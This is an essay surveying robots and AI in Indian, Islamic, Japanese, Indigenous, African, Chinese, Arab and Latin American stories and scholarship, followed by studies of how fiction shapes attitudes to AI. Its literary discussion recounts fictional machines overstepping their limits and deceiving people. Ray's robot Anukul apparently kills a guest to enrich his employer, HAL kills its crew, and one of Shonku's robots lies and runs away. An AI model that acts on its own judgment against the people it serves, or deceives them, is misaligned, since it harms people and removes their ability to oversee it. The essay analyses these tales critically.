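In the legend, the secret of making robots belongs to Roma-visaya, the Greek and Roman world. Robots there trade, farm and execute criminals, and robot assassins hunt down any robot maker who tries to leave. A young man from Pataliputta, in northeastern India, wants to learn the craft so badly that he is reborn in Roma-visaya and marries the master robot maker's daughter. He steals the plans, sews them inside his thigh, and tells his son to get his body to India. The assassins kill him, but the son brings the body there, recovers the plans and builds mechanical warriors for King Ajatasatru,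 who sets them to guard the relics in an underground chamber.

A prophecy says that the warriors will stay on duty until a future king distributes the relics across his realm. Two centuries later that king, Ashoka, finds the chamber, and the warriors, which have no way of recognizing him, attack. In one version, a god helps Ashoka by shooting arrows into the bolts that hold the machines together. In another, the engineer's son explains how to disable and control them. Ashoka ends up commanding them.

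The guards never disobey. Ajatasatru wanted the relics kept safe for the right person, but his machines fight whoever comes in. They can't refuse an order or notice that it has served its purpose, so the only way to stop them is to know how they work, and that knowledge would have helped a thief as much as it helped Ashoka.

Simpler versions of the legend hardly involve a robot. *Two terms* (Karp, 2016), a message to a mailing list for scholars of India, describes one in which the divine craftsman Vissakamma places an ever-turning device over the relics. Karp compares it to the revolving wheel that protects the elixir of immortality in the *Mahabharata*. A spinning trap doesn't obey anyone in an interesting sense, so the legend's relevance to obedient machines depends on the version.

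The legend also doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West, because its robots come from the West. According to Mayor, most scholars assume the story is medieval. She thinks it could be much older, because Greek ambassadors lived at Pataliputta around 300 BC, and Ashoka corresponded with Ptolemy II of Egypt, who had shown off moving statues in a procession. Those contacts make borrowing possible, but she has no record of anyone sending a machine or a plan to India.

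The Quran has a similar story about servants who aren't machines. Jinn are beings made of fire, with minds and wills. God makes some of them build whatever King Solomon wants and threatens to burn any who disobey. Solomon dies leaning on his staff, and the jinn keep working because they think he is watching. They learn that he is dead only when a small creature gnaws through the staff and his body falls. Unlike the relic guardians, they understand what has happened, and the Quran describes their needless work as a humiliating torment.

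These jinn obey out of fear of severe punishment. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar in which Solomon had imprisoned a rebellious jinni. The jinni spent the first centuries promising riches to anyone who released him, then grew so angry that he vowed to kill his rescuer. The fisherman survives by saying he can't believe such a huge creature fit in the jar, and shuts the lid when the jinni climbs back in to prove it.

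The jinni of the lamp in "Aladdin" has a different weakness. He serves whoever holds the lamp. He makes Aladdin rich and builds him a palace, but when a magician tricks Aladdin's wife out of the lamp, the jinni obeys him just as readily and carries off the palace with her in it. He refuses only one order, when Aladdin asks him to hang the egg of a roc, a giant bird, from the palace ceiling. The request infuriates him because he regards the roc as his own master.

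"Aladdin" is an unreliable guide to Arabic tradition, however. Antoine Galland, who translated the *Nights* into French, heard the tale in Paris in 1709 from Hanna Diyab, a storyteller from Aleppo, and nobody has found an Arabic manuscript of it that predates Galland's version. Jinn also differ from robots because, in Islamic belief, they answer to God for what they do, as people do. Stories about jinn who serve humans are therefore about forcing a person to work rather than designing a tool.

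### Astro Boy and the laws for robots

Ito recalls a professor who showed a picture of a robot in a Japanese factory. The robot had a cap and a name, and the workers treated it as a colleague. People often cite Astro Boy, a cheerful robot who is happy to help, as the fictional equivalent, but Osamu Tezuka's comics are largely about how badly people treat robots.

The Astro Boy stories begin with Dr. Tenma building a robot, Astro Boy, to replace his dead son. He sells him to a circus when he realizes that a robot will never grow up. Dr. Ochanomizu, a senior scientist who believes that robots have rights, finds Astro Boy there and takes him in.

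Tezuka also gave his robots ten laws. *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots* (Krebs, 2006) compares them with Asimov's. Both sets forbid robots to harm people, but Tezuka's robots also may not leave the country without permission or change the gender people assigned them. Under other laws, robots exist to serve humanity and must call their maker "father". Asimov's laws are a ranked set of safety rules, whereas many of Tezuka's have nothing to do with safety. Taken together, Tezuka's laws look more like a society's legal code for keeping a lower class subordinate.

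Astro Boy breaks these laws when he has a good enough reason. In one story, he secretly leaves the country to save Dr. Ochanomizu from a criminal. In "The Greatest Robot on Earth", robots refuse immoral orders. Krebs concludes that Tezuka had found a basic problem with autonomous robots: a machine can become autonomous only by breaking free of rigid rules and central control.

Astro Boy is an exception. As Krebs describes the comics, most of the other robots can tell that someone is misusing them, but the laws prevent them from defending themselves. Because they obey, criminals and armies can both use and mistreat them. Asimov's Second Law would also permit much of this, since it lets a robot refuse an order only when obeying would result in harm to a human.

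Several stories are openly about civil rights. In one, a robot wins a presidential election and human opponents try to seize power by force. In "Mad Machine", a robot politician asks for one day off work for robots, called Machine Day, and human opponents threaten to throw the country into chaos. The robots win both times. The Story Museum describes a larger storyline in which Astro Boy leads a revolution for robots to be treated as equals. Tezuka returned to such characters throughout his career. *Robots, Cyborgs & Androids in the Manga of Osamu Tezuka* (Brophy, 2003) calls them a "family of disenfranchised post-humans".

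Astro Boy is friendly to people, but his stories don't present service as a robot's natural or happy condition. Krebs still finds Tezuka too uncritical of technology, because he treats it as neutral and puts nearly all the blame on the people who make and use it. This criticism seems fair. Someone who grew up on these comics might well trust robots but distrust the people who own them.

People may also remember the friendliness and forget the rest. Gray (2026) found that people in Japanese robotics often mentioned friendly robot characters, along with Shinto and Buddhism, when explaining why they were open to artificial beings. Gray treats these explanations as ways particular communities understand and justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview. Some enthusiasts have dropped obedience entirely. With Robots' *Asimov's Laws Have Been Rewritten in Japan (again)* reports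 that a group called Robot Friendly presented New Three Laws at the 2025 Osaka expo that call for people and robots to respect each other.

Japan's other famous fictional robot, Doraemon, is a blue cat from the twenty-second century. A descendant of Nobita, a lazy and unlucky schoolboy, sends him back in time to improve the boy's prospects. Doraemon has a pocket full of gadgets, and in a typical episode Nobita begs for one to get out of trouble, uses it to show off or take revenge, and makes things worse. Doraemon can refuse, and he often scolds or warns the boy first, but he usually gives in. The gadgets mostly work as intended, and the trouble comes from a soft-hearted helper giving powerful tools to a child with poor judgment. The stories therefore show misuse rather than loss of control, though the misuse is funny and rarely does lasting harm.

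### A servant who expects to be thanked

Satyajit Ray, best known abroad as a film director, also wrote popular science fiction in Bengali. His story "Anukul" (1976) is about a robot servant who may have murdered someone for his employer's benefit.

Nikunja rents Anukul from an agency in Calcutta. The robot looks like a man of twenty-two and does all the housework except cooking. *Intelligence beyond artificiality* (Das, 2022) quotes the agency's instructions from the English translation. Nikunja must say "please" and "thank you", and he must never hit Anukul, who would take revenge with a high-voltage shock from his finger. When Nikunja asks whether the shock could kill, the answer is "Certainly".

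In a way, Anukul comes with laws too, but they bind the customer. Nikunja follows them, and he and the robot become friends. When a visitor addresses Anukul with *tui*, a Bengali word for "you" that is rude in this setting, the robot answers rudely.

Then Nikunja runs short of money and struggles to pay the rent for Anukul. He tells the robot, and according to Biswas (2025), in *Satyajit Ray Had Warned Us About AI!*, Anukul starts working on a solution. Nikunja's uncle Nibaran comes to stay, and one day he gets some of the words wrong while singing a song by the poet Rabindranath Tagore. When Anukul corrects him, Nibaran slaps the robot, and Anukul kills him with a shock. Nikunja inherits 1.15 million rupees.

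Anukul says he was paying Nibaran back for the slap. If so, he is a servant who will kill over an insult, which Asimov's First Law forbids but the agency advertises. The timing suggests something worse, that Anukul knew Nikunja needed money and provoked the bad-tempered Nibaran into the one act that would get him killed. On that reading, Anukul served Nikunja extremely well, rather than rebelling, by carrying out a wish that Nikunja never expressed and perhaps never had. Biswas notes that Sujoy Ghosh's 2017 film version adds a brief glance between Nikunja and the robot, which makes the second reading harder to dismiss.

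Critics disagree about the story's moral. Das considers Asimov's laws a form of control with an imperial flavor, and sees Anukul as a robot with dignity whose relationship with Nikunja points toward people and machines living in harmony. Dhokiya (2025), in *The Post-humanistic Turmoil*, reads the story as a warning that technology must remain a servant and not become a controller. Das is right that Anukul demands respect and that Nikunja benefits from giving it, but the death of Nibaran, a guest, makes it hard to call the household harmonious. Dhokiya's moral doesn't quite fit either, because Anukul may have killed Nibaran by being a good servant. The Statesman also connects the story with the heavy unemployment that Bengal suffered in the 1970s.

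Ray's other robots, in his stories about the eccentric inventor Professor Shonku, are gentler, but they also do things nobody told them to do. The robot Bidhushekhar supposedly can't think for himself, yet he shakes his head when Shonku reaches for the wrong chemical while building a rocket. On the way to Mars, he throws the rocket into reverse and warns of terrible danger. Later he lies about the inhabitants of another planet and runs away from Shonku.

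Shonku's next robot, Robu, can do only what Shonku has taught him, until another scientist links him telepathically to Shonku. When a rival inventor's robot threatens Shonku, the link alerts Robu, who comes to the rescue without an order. In "Kompu" (1978), a computer that can answer 500 million questions develops a mind and tells someone that only a fool asks a question he already knows the answer to. Such independence saves Shonku's life in one story and leaves him with a lying robot in another, so Ray doesn't treat it as good or bad in general.

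### A sample of 115 fictional AIs

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) classified 115 fictional AIs with the help of Japanese experts.

The researchers worked with Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, a professional association. They held online discussions with 15 of its experts, then chose six critics and one writer to help set the criteria in a half-day meeting. The experts looked for influential or unusual works and for variety in date and medium. Of the 115 AIs, 55 come from works first published in Japan, 52 in the United States, three in Britain, two in Poland and one in the Czech Republic. The other two come from works released worldwide. Most of the AIs (93) first appeared in novels.

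Two experts rated each AI on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for nine features:

- how friendly it is to people
- how general its abilities are
- how conscious it is
- whether it acts as part of a crowd
- how connected it is to a network
- how well it uses language
- how well it learns
- how physical it is
- how human it looks

The raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance). The researchers then grouped the AIs by similarity, using the differences between their ratings to calculate a distance for each pair. They used Ward's method, which starts with every AI in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups, and they stopped at four groups. For the grouping they used 11 features, adding the number of makers and the AI's independence from humans, although they had decided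 that those two didn't suit a numerical scale.

| Type | AIs | Conscious | Looks human | Networked | Friendly | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, Asimov's robots |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.82 | Skynet from *The Terminator* |

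The second type, which the paper's summary calls "intelligent machines", contains the least intelligent AIs in the sample, mostly inflexible devices that do one job. The name "buddy" also doesn't suit every helper in that group, which includes HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The infrastructure type consists of systems that run buildings or whole societies, and every example dates from 1970 or later.

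Japanese and American characters share these types. Astro Boy is the same type as Asimov's robots, and Yukikaze is the same type as HAL. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the two countries imagine entirely different kinds of machine. The same Japanese experts chose the works from both countries, and they may have picked American AIs that make sense to Japanese readers. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a Japanese background, and that American science fiction has strongly influenced Japan's.

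The study is good evidence of the range of AIs that well-read Japanese specialists consider important, but not of how common each type is. When several AIs were alike, the experts were supposed to include only the original, so a character type that writers had copied a hundred times could count once. The sample also doesn't show which stories the public knows, since specialists read far more widely than most people and this group chose mainly novels. The sample contains nothing from China, India or the Arab world.

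It also provides little evidence about obedience. The closest feature is independence from humans, one of the two that the researchers found hard to score, and its averages for the four types range only from 0.87 to 0.95. The researchers compared the types with one another, not Japanese works with American ones, so their results can't show whether robots in Japanese fiction are more obedient, or even friendlier, than American robots.

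## Who answers for the machine: kinship, harmony and colonial power

Osamu Tezuka blamed nearly everything that goes wrong with robots on the people who make and own them. Many scholars and artists who write about AI from Indigenous, African, Asian or Latin American perspectives similarly focus less on what goals a machine might have than on who owns it, whom it affects and what those people owe each other. Some conclude that their traditions make AI less frightening, while others think that people in poorer countries have more reason to worry.

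### Machines as relatives

In 2017 Joi Ito published a manifesto, "Resisting Reduction", against the belief that computers can solve every problem. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), four Indigenous artists and scholars, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, argue that Ito didn't go far enough because he still put human flourishing first. They propose including AI in the circle of relationships that, in many Indigenous traditions, already includes animals, rocks and wind.

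Kinship in this sense involves work. Arista retells the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose body the taro plant grows. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tends the plant, and it feeds everyone who comes after. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals with poi, which is made from taro. Arista wants people to treat AI with the same two-way care. She says people now imagine it as a tool or a slave that adds to the wealth and *mana* (power or prestige) of its developers.

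Kite's Lakota example is more demanding. In the *huŋká* ceremony, which makes two people relatives, the person who wants a relative has to provide a feast and should give away everything they own. Kite also points out that AI is made of minerals as well as code. In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that can speak, so anyone who enters a relationship with AI also enters one with the mines. A company would then have to answer for its whole supply chain.

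In early 2018 Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, and his wife gave a dinner party for mostly Native guests from several nations, where he suggested accepting AIs as kin. Most guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote to him later that AI had already advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, was more open, and immediately worked out that a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. But he would accept an AI as kin only conditionally, and he thought many Cree people would refuse outright.

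One dinner party is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that people who find spirit in rocks will feel at ease with robots. Lewis and his co-authors don't make that assumption. They write that none of them speaks for a community and that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing.

Pechawis fears anonymous superintelligences that work for governments and corporations and repeat their makers' mistakes with less accountability. He says he isn't worried about rogue ones "going Skynet", but his fear is closer to the usual worry about loss of control than he suggests, since a powerful system that nobody can hold to account is already partly out of control. He offers little advice on what to do about such a system. He quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who recommends covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis", but a covenant doesn't help much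 if the stronger side breaks it. Pechawis also suggests that Indigenous people build their own AI, though he concedes that they make up 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so they could produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

Later Indigenous work on AI is more practical. In 2020 Lewis edited a position paper with guidelines for designers, including that communities should control their own data and that every layer of a system, down to the hardware, should be designed ethically. Arista's chapter in Cave and Dihal's collection is about data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about itself. Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* cites Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, as an example of how communities can challenge corporate control and state surveillance. These measures settle who controls a system, but they wouldn't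 stop a system that escaped that control.

### The spirit child and the community

Rachel Adams's chapter in the same collection compares AI to the *ogbanje*. In the tradition of the Igbo people of southeastern Nigeria, an ogbanje is a spirit that is born as a human child, dies young and returns to the same mother to be born again. The comparison is interesting because an ogbanje looks human and lives in a family but has loyalties outside it.

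Nigerian novelists have treated this figure very differently. In Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* (1958), Ekwefi has lost nine of her ten children. A medicine man slashes the body of one dead child to discourage the spirit from coming back. Years later he digs up a buried pebble that ties her surviving daughter to the spirit world, which is meant to persuade the girl to stay among the living. In Akwaeke Emezi's *Freshwater* (2018), several spirits compete for control of a young woman called the Ada, and they narrate most of the book. The Ada never doubts that they exist, and she reluctantly learns to live with them.

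So Igbo readers have a model for living with a nonhuman mind, but Achebe's characters are not relaxed about it. They try to find and destroy the hidden thing that gives the spirit its other allegiance, which resembles a safety measure. The comparison is less useful on responsibility, because nobody builds an ogbanje and so there is no maker to blame. An ogbanje also brings grief to one family at a time, whereas a company can run the same AI system in a million places.

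*Ubuntu*, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, means something like humanness. People usually explain it with the proverb that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, someone who does harm has damaged a relationship and has a duty to repair it, and the people around them may share that duty. Applied to AI, ubuntu would spread responsibility across developers, buyers and operators instead of assigning it to a single culprit. Judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court appealed to ubuntu in 1995 when they abolished the death penalty.

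Segun argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* that the drive to put AI into every part of life endangers two values prized in nearly all published versions of sub-Saharan ethics. The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) reports a conversation with De Vries, who sees solidarity as healing the damage that oppression has left in institutions. The article concludes that AI designers must include repair in their work. De Vries also warns against casting big technology companies and Kenyan data workers as simple villains and victims, although she thinks the workers need proper protection, psychological support and stable jobs.

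A well-known weakness of shared responsibility is that a company can escape blame when many others are also responsible. Courts can address this by assigning each party a share of the blame. It is harder to see how an ethic of repair applies to an AI disaster too large to repair. Ubuntu gives people a reason to avoid such a disaster, but no particular guidance on how much risk to accept.

### Software as empire

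Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, sees the danger in Africa's relationship with Western technology companies. Her chapter in Cave and Dihal's collection, "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", compares these companies with colonial powers. She argues that while colonial governments took land and resources by force, the companies take data and gain influence over social and political life by offering technical solutions to social problems. Their products crowd out local ones, which leaves African countries dependent on foreign software and infrastructure.

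One of Birhane's examples is digital lending, in which companies use people's data to decide who can borrow. She sees this as turning people's lives into raw material for somebody else's profit, while supporters describe it as bringing banking to the poor. She blames technology hubs in Nairobi, Lagos and Addis Ababa as well as foreigners, because the hubs have adopted many of the same values.

The comparison with empire is strongest on dependence. A government that runs its services on a foreign company's system can't easily inspect or replace it. The comparison is weaker on force, because people can decline a loan from an app but could not decline a colonial army. When a Kenyan lender exploits Kenyan borrowers, "predatory lending" describes the problem at least as well as "colonization".

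Birhane's argument is a dominance narrative, in which AI gives one group power over others, and it assumes that the companies remain in control. It would still be relevant if they lost control, because a country that depends on systems it didn't build and doesn't host would share the consequences of a failure it had almost no say in preventing. But somebody who accepts her argument could reasonably conclude that the remedy is African ownership, which wouldn't make an unreliable system safe.

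Her position also conflicts with the idea of machines as kin. In a 2020 paper, she and Jelle van Dijk argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that debating robot rights distracts from the people AI harms. Citing both Birhane and Lewis for "the non-Western view" therefore overlooks their disagreement.

Nnedi Okorafor, an American writer with Nigerian parents, brings the two concerns together in "Spider the Artist" (2008). The Nigerian government and foreign oil companies use spider-like robots to guard pipelines in the Niger Delta. The robots, which villagers call Zombies, kill anyone who touches a pipe. Eme, whose husband beats her, goes out to the pipeline to play her father's guitar. One of the Zombies listens, then begins to make music with her. When villagers later break open a pipe to steal fuel, the other robots attack and the fuel catches fire, but Eme's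 companion protects her. By the end the Zombies no longer obey their makers, and Eme hopes that she and her companion can arrange a truce between people and Zombies.

Okorafor blames both the owners and the machines. The owners built machines that put oil before the people living next to it, and the machines then do dreadful things of their own accord. In the story, colonial extraction causes the loss of control, so readers can fear both. However, the story first appeared in an American anthology, and it is better evidence of what a writer can do with the theme than of what people in the Delta think about robots.

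Many other African writers have written about AI. Brittle Paper's *Binary Bisecting* (2023) is an anthology of stories and poems. In *Digital Neo-Colonialism and Artificial Intelligence in "Binary Bisecting"*, Wiesmayer (2025) interprets the anthology in those terms, though titles such as "Love, Incorporated" and "Retail Therapy" suggest that its contributors were also interested in romance and shopping.

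### Harmony, and the gardener who refused a machine

Bing Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organization. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, offers three reasons why perceived existential risks from AI have caused much less panic in China than in the West:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above the rest of the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so an AI could be just another kind of super-being.
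- The *I Ching*, the ancient book behind much of Confucian and Daoist thought, treats constant change as normal, so an uncertain future is less alarming.
- All three traditions stress self-cultivation. Philosophers trained in them tend to look for the danger in human faults such as greed and rivalry, and doubt that people can build moral machines without first improving themselves.

Song is more careful than some of the people who repeat her argument. She reports that many Chinese philosophers are deeply worried about human autonomy and about life losing its purpose. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties on which their ethics rests. She also says that many of her colleagues don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. That is a prediction about technology, unrelated to harmony, and it was much safer when she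 reported it than it is now.

More damagingly, she also concedes that a human-centered outlook is still common in rapidly industrializing China. If so, the old philosophies can't explain today's calm about AI simply by having made people less human-centered. They might have a subtler influence, through proverbs or school lessons, but someone would have to show that. An essay on Laozi isn't evidence of what people in Beijing think about chatbots.

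The texts also conflict with each other. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding book of Daoism, a gardener waters his plants by carrying a jar up from a well. When a disciple of Confucius tells him about a device that can water a hundred plots in a day with little effort, the gardener says he already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on cunning machines acquire cunning hearts. Big Think (2025), in an excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, notes that Song draws on schools whose early members often rebuked machines. The excerpt also gives her some support, noting that Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing and that contemporary Confucians such as Li Chenyang have proposed a place for AIs in "graded love", in which people owe more to those closest to them. But it warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily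 serve business and geopolitical interests.

A report for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence similarly argues from literature that supernatural beings in Chinese mythology are often benign and may reward people who treat them well, so people should be less likely to see a superhuman AI as a rival. But not all spirits in Chinese literature are benign. In Pu Songling's tale "The Painted Skin", a man takes in a beautiful woman who turns out to be a demon wearing a painted human skin, and it tears out his heart. MOSS, the computer in the film *The Wandering Earth II*, isn't benign either.

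People who write about harmony between humans and AI may still be frightened of AI. The Berggruen Institute lists Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese AI researcher, as the contributor of a chapter on building a harmonious society of humans and AI to a volume that Song edited. In 2023 he also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He evidently sees harmony as something to work for rather than a reason to worry less.

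Song thinks AI should be guided, and sometimes suppressed, out of respect for natural ways of life, so she isn't arguing for leaving developers alone. But she doesn't explain how people would suppress a system more capable than they are. The comparison with living alongside immortals doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the immortals don't want to take over the planet.

### Imported robots and imported chips

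In October 2019 artists, technologists, academics and journalists met in Cairo to discuss stories about AI in the Arab world. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) combines their discussions with a literature review. The same five authors wrote the chapter on the Middle East and North Africa in Cave and Dihal's collection.

They found that most of the region's stories about robots come from abroad. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* compete with Japanese cartoons, the most famous of which is *Grendizer*. Local productions have less money and borrow heavily. *Al Nihaya* ("The End"), an Egyptian television series about a cyborg, takes much from *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, but its politics are local. It is set in Jerusalem in 2120, after Arab states have won a war for the city and the United States has fallen apart.

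Local authors also write about AI uprisings. The Egyptian Society for Science Fiction, which Hosam El Zembely founded in 2012, has published work on AI's revolt against humanity. But in a popular Egyptian comedy sketch from the 1980s, a female robot called Ruby cheerfully obeys the man of the house. Mohamed Hamama, a journalist at the workshop, linked such characters to real inequality between women and men.

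The participants talked mostly about power. One worried that self-driving cars could put immigrant taxi drivers in Dubai out of work. Dihal and colleagues also describe Israeli forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at the Qalandia checkpoint, and the death of Abdulraheem al-Huwaiti, who had protested against his tribe's eviction from land that Saudi Arabia wanted for Neom, a planned city that would run on AI. One panelist argued that in such settings it means little to say that people can choose to use AI for good. Islam came up explicitly only once, when someone asked whether a driverless car could comply with Sharia, and nobody answered.

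Dihal and colleagues conclude that stories significantly influence the future of AI in the region, but less explicitly than in English-speaking countries. They look for this influence in start-ups and online communities as well as in novels and films, which makes the claim very hard to test. If an Egyptian bus-booking app counts as a narrative, nearly any technology could be cited as evidence that narratives matter. The participants were also experts with a professional interest in the subject, so other people in the region may see things differently.

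The dependence they describe is easier to document, and some people see it as an achievement. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* presents Gulf computing centers that use American chips, cloud platforms and security protocols as a way to spread American standards across three continents. Arafeh (2025), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, expects uneven investment to widen the gap between countries in the region, so for Tunisians or Jordanians the Gulf states may be part of the problem.

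Cave and Dihal's Latin American chapters deal with art and fiction. Edward King writes about Brazilian Afrofuturism, which imagines Black futures, as a form of resistance to racist algorithms. The Mexican artist Raúl Cruz covers AI in the region's art, and Macarena Areco covers Chilean science fiction. Chile has an unusual local source for such stories in Cybersyn, a network that Salvador Allende's socialist government began building in the early 1970s to help manage the economy. The project ended with the military coup of 1973. In Jorge Baradit's novel *Synco* (2008), the coup fails and the network grows into the nervous system of an apparently perfect state that turns out to be rotten.

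Public debate about AI in Latin America doesn't necessarily follow the region's novelists. In 2024, Global Voices mapped the main narratives about data and AI in five countries. Its researcher in Brazil found three about AI, all concerning regulation: the left wanted Brazil to lead the world in regulating AI, conservatives wanted rules that would help business, and free-market liberals thought rules would hold the industry back. In El Salvador, the researcher found no important narratives about AI. Salvadorans did discuss spying by their government, but didn't connect it to AI. One researcher can miss much of a national debate, but these findings suggest that AI surveillance may worry scholars of the region more than it worries the public.

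### The charge of romanticism

A common criticism of this literature is that it romanticizes traditions and treats whole continents as if they held a single view. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) shows why critics complain. Younas argues that Islamic, Confucian, African and Indigenous American traditions don't necessarily treat powerful new beings as a catastrophe. One of his examples is the Dajjal, who in Islamic tradition is a false messiah who will deceive much of humanity before the end of the world. Yet believers pray for protection from the Dajjal, even though they may trust that God is in control. Younas also observes that dinosaurs came and went without a moral apocalypse, but this is unlikely to reassure people who are worried about extinction.

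Traditions can also be newer than they look. The philosopher Christian Gade traced written uses of "ubuntu" back to 1846. Until about 1950, writers used it for a quality a person might have. The earliest texts he found that explain it with the proverb that a person is a person through other persons date from 1993 to 1995, as apartheid was ending. South Africans needed a shared ethic then, and they made one partly from older ideas.

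Defenders can reasonably reply that a moral idea doesn't have to be ancient or universally held to be worth using. Nobody rejects human rights because most medieval Europeans hadn't heard of them. The more careful writers also say plainly whom they speak for. Pechawis, for example, claims to represent only himself. And people who object to generalizations about Africa often generalize about "the West", whose fiction includes both the murderous creature of *Frankenstein* and the helpful R2-D2.

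This reply works for the ideas as ethics, but not as explanations of public opinion. A proposal that people ought to treat AI according to kinship or ubuntu doesn't depend on how many people already believe in either. But these ideas can explain why people in Lagos or Honolulu fear AI less, if they do, only if enough people there hold them.

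## What experiments and exposure studies show about fiction and attitudes to AI

Even a story that everyone in a country knows may leave their opinions unchanged. Researchers test whether stories affect opinions in two main ways. In experiments, they give a story to some people and not to others, then compare the groups. In exposure studies, they ask people what they watch and see whether heavy viewers think differently from light ones. Most of this work comes from Europe and the United States, and little of it measures views about AI escaping human control.

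### Three routes from a story to an attitude

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people who are absorbed in a story are less inclined to dispute its message. If so, a single film can move a viewer's attitudes toward its message, and the most absorbed viewers should change most. *The Terminator* should make people warier of AI, and *WALL-E*, with its lovable robot, should make them less wary.

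George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed in 1976 that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, an effect called cultivation. A single film hardly matters, because the effect comes from what most of the stories have in common. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. If most films about AI are menacing, science fiction fans should worry about AI more than other people do. The claim that Japan loves robots because of its cartoons depends on cultivation, since it's about years of childhood viewing.

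A third idea is that stories help people make sense of things they have never encountered. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues argue that new technology can be unsettling because people don't know what to expect from it or how it fits into their lives, and that a story shows them both. On this account, even a neutral story about a robot should make people more willing to accept one, and the effect should be largest for people who know least about robots. But Appel and colleagues accept that a film in which human arrogance produces a dangerous machine might put people off.

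### Science fiction and awe in China

Some of the largest recent experiments took place in China. Fuzhong Wu and Zheng Zhang ran three studies to test whether science fiction makes people feel more connected to humanity as a whole, which psychologists call identification with all humanity. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes the studies.

In the first study, 1,060 adults from across China each recalled how films from one of 12 genres had made them feel. Science fiction produced the most awe. In the second, two experiments with nearly 1,000 people in total, participants read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. In one experiment, the people in the story fled either an asteroid or a wildfire. Those who read the science fiction felt more awe and identified more with humanity than the other groups did.

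Both groups read about people escaping a disaster, so the comparison with the wildfire makes it more likely that the science fiction itself caused the difference. But participants answered the questions straight after reading, and neither the asteroid nor the wildfire involved AI. Wu and Zhang didn't measure worry about AI, and it's hard to guess what they would have found. Someone who feels close to all of humanity might worry more about a machine that could kill everyone, or less about a foreign country building the best AI.

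In the third study, Wu and Zhang surveyed 543 college students three times over two months. Students who consumed more science fiction later reported more awe in daily life, and then more identification with humanity. The influence also seemed to run the other way, since students who already identified strongly with humanity consumed more science fiction the following month.

### Stories about helpful robots

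Older experiments dealt with robots directly. Telenoid, a pale Japanese robot with a humanlike face and stumps for limbs, makes some people uneasy. This unease is an example of the "uncanny valley", an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He thought people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and suddenly seem eerie.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel report that 75 people interacted with the robot Telenoid after reading a short story, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, people who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than people in the other two groups did. Since the leaflet also described the robot, information alone doesn't explain the difference. But each group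 had only about 25 people, so the result needs repeating. Eeriness is also very different from AI risk, and someone who finds a robot appealing may still not want AI to control nuclear weapons.

Appel then worked with Mara and others on an experiment with a full-length film. They recruited 65 students and kept 56, leaving out those who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), an American film in which an aging jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about journalists and a man with a time machine.

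The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what care robots do. They scored a full point higher than the other group on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 about two weeks later. However, they weren't significantly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up, with a standard error of about 0.25 both times. The true effect could therefore range from a modest fall to a fairly large rise.

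The gain in clarity is also not very surprising. One of the statements students rated was that they could name several chores in which a service robot could help an elderly person. That was clearly easier for people who had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot look after Frank.

Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect instead. The film made the idea of a care robot clearer to students (by 1.00). Students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their values (0.38 for each point of clarity), and those who felt this were more willing to use one (0.79 for each point of fit). Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect of 0.30, which is statistically significant.

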